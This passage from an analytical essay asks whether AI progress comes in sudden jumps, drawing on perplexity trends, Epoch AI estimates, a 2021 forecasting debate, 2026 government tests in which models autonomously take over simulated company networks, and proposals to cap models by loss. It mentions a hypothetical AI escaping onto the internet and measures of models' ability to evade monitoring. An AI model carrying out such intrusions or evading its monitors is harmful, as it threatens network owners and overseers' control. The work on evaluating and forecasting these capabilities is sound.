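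The draft also has some harder evidence. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, which is around 500 times smaller. But the comparison is uneven, because researchers had trained BERT further on each task, while GPT-3 saw only a handful of examples in its prompt. As nost recognised, the result could mean that scale had added little, or that the test badly understated GPT-3's ability. The draft also predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning, and later models have proved that wrong. The smallest new models may still have been the big step in 2018 and 2019, but that view rests on one experienced user's impression.

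Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and their colleagues measured progress over this period in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared the perplexity of 231 models with their dates and the computing power used to train them, and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. They also estimated that the transformer, the neural network design behind BERT and every GPT model, brought a gain equal to almost two years of this kind of progress.

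Two years of progress is a lot for one invention. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, it amounts to close to an eightfold reduction. But it is far short of a ten-year discontinuity, and it would be even smaller on AI Impacts' measure, because perplexity was also falling as developers used more computing power. The two-year figure is uncertain, since Epoch AI warns that its model can't reliably estimate the effect of particular innovations.

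Scale seems to have mattered more. Epoch AI attributes 60% to 95% of the gains to more computing power and data, and finds that the growth in computing power accelerated around 2018. This fits the idea that something changed before GPT-3, but the change was mainly in how fast developers scaled up their models. It also supports the sceptic's view that spending is the thing to track.

### The acceleration in 2024

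A more recent change looks similar. In a later analysis, Epoch AI tracked 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year after that. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with leading labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

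The evidence for an acceleration is good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, two lines fitted better than a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity. It did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would also be steeper at the end but has no single point of change. A separate measure from the evaluation organisation METR, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

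Epoch AI's method could not have found a jump, because it required the two lines to meet, but the individual scores don't contain an obvious one either. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year after GPT-3.5, and scored about seven points higher, slightly less than a year of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the previous record by almost six points after about three months, at the end of 2024. AI Impacts' formula would put o1 about five months ahead of the pre-2024 trend. At the newer rate, a ten-year jump would be about 155 points, roughly three times the rise in the best score between December 2021 and December 2025.

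## Whether a smooth benchmark trend settles the question

Barnett's perplexity chart puts GPT-3 one or two years ahead of schedule. In November 2021 Gwern replied that this could be true and still not matter, because nobody knew beforehand what a small drop in perplexity would enable a model to do. If so, even a perfect record of past scores would have been little help in predicting GPT-3's abilities.

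Gwern illustrated this by imagining an interview with a forecaster who has drawn a straight line through past scores. The forecaster can extend the line and estimate how much computing time the next improvement will take, but does not know at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. Gwern wrote that OpenAI's researchers had faith in scaling but could not have predicted in 2015 that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters. Gwern suspected that the perplexity curve is smooth only because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs.

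Gwern also objected to treating a trend as an explanation. On this view, progress is a stack of S-curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the trend continues only if another method takes over. In Go, for example, a line drawn through the ratings of older programs could pass through AlphaGo's, but programs that relied only on the older search method had stalled, and in 2021 they were still nowhere near human champions. Gwern accused AI Impacts of arguing that deep learning was unimportant because results on ImageNet followed a trend, and called this "sheer numerology". The accusation is unfair, because AI Impacts measured how early AlexNet's result came, and a method can be enormously important without putting a record ten years ahead of the trend.

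Another participant wondered why, if new methods are so important, they don't arrive early more often and push records far above the trend. One possible answer is that a better method invented early would perform badly until computers were fast enough for it. The record would then look smooth whether or not the invention came early, and that smoothness would not guarantee that another invention was on its way.

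Still, a trend can be informative even if we can't use it to predict when particular events will happen. One participant compared perplexity to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have used Moore's law to predict the iPhone, but it did suggest that more surprising progress was coming. That seems right, though such a trend is little help in predicting which surprise comes next.

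### Milestones and the lines beneath them

Yudkowsky said that Gwern's questions were the ones he cared about. People want to know when humans will land on the Moon, he argued, and they can't work that out from a smooth trend in brain size over a million years. He accepted that smooth trends might underlie even the end of the world. Someone who had watched other planets develop AI might be able to use those trends to predict the important events, but we have no such experience.

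Go shows what the missing information would look like. Players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, which predict the share of games a program will win against a human:

$$\text{expected share} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{human}} - R_{\text{program}})/400}}$$

A program rated 400 points below a champion should win about 9% of games, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. A program's rating can therefore rise steadily while its results against the champion go from mostly losses to mostly wins within a few years. Anyone who knows the champion's rating can predict this change. But nobody knew what perplexity a language model would need to reach to gain most of the abilities that Gwern listed.

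Barnett replied that researchers study how perplexity relates to performance on particular tasks. In a Google chatbot paper, for example, perplexity had a nearly linear relationship with a score for how sensible and specific the chatbot's replies were. He expected sharp breaks to be much rarer than relationships like this one. He also found it "a bit suspicious" that the quantity that supposedly jumped was hard to measure, while the one that changed smoothly was easy to measure.

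Christiano added that forecasters usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, rather than perplexity. He was happy to predict benchmark results, the jobs AI would do and how much people would pay for them. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Barnett challenged Yudkowsky to name a jump in advance. Yudkowsky admitted that the right milestones are hard to define even in hindsight, which makes them hard to bet on. He asked Christiano to predict some milestones instead.

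*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* extended GPT-3's benchmark trends to larger models, but it warned that such extrapolations get much less reliable the further they go. It projected that many of the benchmarks would remain unbeaten after another hundredfold increase in computing power, so its most important predictions were "quite shaky".

Christiano's challenge is fair, because a theory that predicts jumps without specifying where they will occur is hard to test. But the lack of specific predictions also counts against his side. As another participant pointed out, being able to predict a model's abilities from its size would be extremely valuable, so the absence of such forecasts suggests they were too hard to make.

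### Arithmetic and revenue

GPT-3's arithmetic is the best evidence for Gwern's view. Anyone can easily measure it by giving a model a thousand sums and counting the correct answers, so Barnett's suspicion doesn't apply. Barnett himself accepted that it might be a real break with past progress.

The ability may nevertheless improve gradually with size. One participant suggested that performance on sums follows an S-curve as models grow, but developers build models at only a few sizes. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and a step that large can take a model from the bottom of the curve to halfway up. The participant worried that a dangerous ability could arrive in the same way, with no weaker version appearing first as a warning.

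Nobody in the discussion produced a dated series of arithmetic scores from before GPT-3, although Barnett asked for that kind of evidence. The arithmetic example therefore shows how an ability can rise sharply between two models, but not how many years early it arrived.

Revenue is a weaker example. One participant supposed, for the sake of argument, that GPT-3 was the first language model to succeed commercially. Revenue from language models would then have been zero for years before suddenly starting to rise, and nobody could have predicted when from Penn Treebank scores without knowing what score a product needed. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue. He expected the revenue curve to look continuous afterwards, and the other participant mostly agreed.

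AI Impacts excludes first moves from zero for much the same reason. But the participant who brought up revenue thought that the points where trends start and stop are often the most informative. For example, the economic value of horses probably followed fairly smooth trends for long periods, but understanding its history requires knowing about stirrups and cars. This is a good reason to study how trends begin, though not to treat the first dollar of revenue as a sudden jump.

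### First versions and hindsight

A sudden beginning matters more if the first version is useful. In a 2022 post for AI Impacts, Korzekwa observed that the first version of a major new technology is "almost always terrible". The easiest way to reach a milestone is to sacrifice everything else. For instance, engineers had to favour range over carrying a useful load to get a First World War bomber across the Atlantic.

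A technology tends to improve quickly after its first version, because that version leaves many easy changes to make and people learn from using it. In less than ten years, nuclear weapons went from large devices of about 25 kilotons to artillery shells of 15 kilotons and bombs of 25 megatons. But the atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor. Its builders needed a working weapon quickly and had very little nuclear material, so they solved many practical problems before their first test.

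If AI follows the usual pattern, people should see a clumsy version of a dangerous ability before a good one, but they may not have long to react. Korzekwa had not checked the patterns rigorously, and he accepted that there might be no clear "first version" of an AI that transforms the world. He also thought the history of nuclear weapons should make people more worried about AI.

Korzekwa often found that little-known advances before a famous invention had been fast enough to shrink or eliminate its apparent jump. A commenter on Sempere's 2020 study had already objected to this kind of finding, arguing that with enough archives and hindsight, almost anything looks continuous, even the Industrial Revolution or the spread of the coronavirus. The commenter thought it better to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as the arrival of large ships was for the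 Aztecs, even if ships had improved gradually.

Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, and he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. If he had wrongly treated other cases as gradual, his 24% figure for big jumps would be too low.

That is a good defence of his count. The complaint also mostly doesn't apply to AI Impacts, which looked for metrics that jumped. It is a bigger problem when someone picks one smooth metric after the event to argue that a single AI system was unsurprising. But almost any technology is sudden for somebody, so the commenter's alternative would need its own rules for what counts as sudden.

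### The 2026 hacking tests

In the 2021 discussion, the participant who raised revenue also made a rough prediction that sometime before 2050, AI would become able to do serious security analysis of software from 2020. The participant expected this change to look sudden in retrospect, even though performance on toy problems would probably have risen smoothly beforehand.

Recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, fit this description quite well. The institute builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can take them over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the hardest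 network, while the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the network had stronger security than the earlier one, and nobody had planted a way in. Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

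Other tests show a more gradual change between the same generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of hacking scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the hard challenges in another set, it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenges at the highest level. These gains are large but much smaller than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

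Part of the difference may come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an attack has $n$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

A model that is 90% reliable on each step of a 32-step task finishes about 3% of the time. At 95% reliability it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model can recover from mistakes, but the same effect seems to appear in the April test. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps but finished only three times in ten.

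The sudden result is still real. A company cares whether an attacker takes over its network, and it may be safe from a model that completes most of an attack but not all of it. The smooth measure and the sudden one are both accurate, but only the sudden one shows when a model can take over the network.

### Why AI Impacts' rules can't settle it

The survey's method is of little use here. On the hardest network, the best completion rate went straight from zero to 100%, and the survey's rules would exclude that jump because it was a first rise from zero. Even if a few low scores had come first, whether the jump counted as sudden progress would depend almost entirely on how a researcher at AI Impacts chose to extrapolate them.

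Percentage scores cause another problem because they are capped at 100%. If a score has been rising by ten points a year, even a leap from 0% to 100% is worth only ten years of progress on a linear trend, before subtracting the time elapsed. A percentage score rising at this rate or faster can therefore never jump the ten years ahead that AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires, however suddenly it improves.

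AI Impacts usually responds by looking for a broader metric with a longer history. The AI Security Institute has one for hacking. It tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would require a roughly 48-million-fold increase, such as from one-hour tasks to tasks that take an expert more than 5,000 years.

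The broader trend didn't give reliable dates either. In November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months, but newer models then beat its projections. Christiano is right that people can forecast measures like this one, but the institute's surprise at its own test supports Yudkowsky's claim that a trend can be visible while the date of an important event remains unclear.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

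The dispute over perplexity returned in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Companies would agree not to pass a certain level until they could better monitor their models' behaviour. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements as a first step, although he wrote that they would help competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

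OpenAI measures how well its models predict internal code that it keeps out of their training, and reports the result as a loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. No one could have predicted such a change in ability from those two numbers alone, which was Gwern's complaint. But OpenAI can now match at least one ability to a loss, if only in hindsight.

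Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. As Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. It is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Two models can therefore have the same loss and very different abilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of Kaplan's examples, with abilities scored on an index of Anthropic's own:

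| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The exact gaps depend on Anthropic's index, but they are hard to reconcile with a limit based on loss alone. They also weaken Barnett's reply to Gwern, at least for recent models. Perplexity may track many abilities when developers rely on pretraining, but it can't measure the abilities they add afterwards.

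Kaplan also had practical objections. Each company tests on its own code, so their losses are not directly comparable, and a company could change its figure by altering the training or the test format. A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. Pachocki allowed for other measurements alongside loss, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear.

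Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. For setting limits, he would add measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what Gwern and Yudkowsky wanted to know, but a new measure needs some history before anyone can tell a jump from its ordinary trend.
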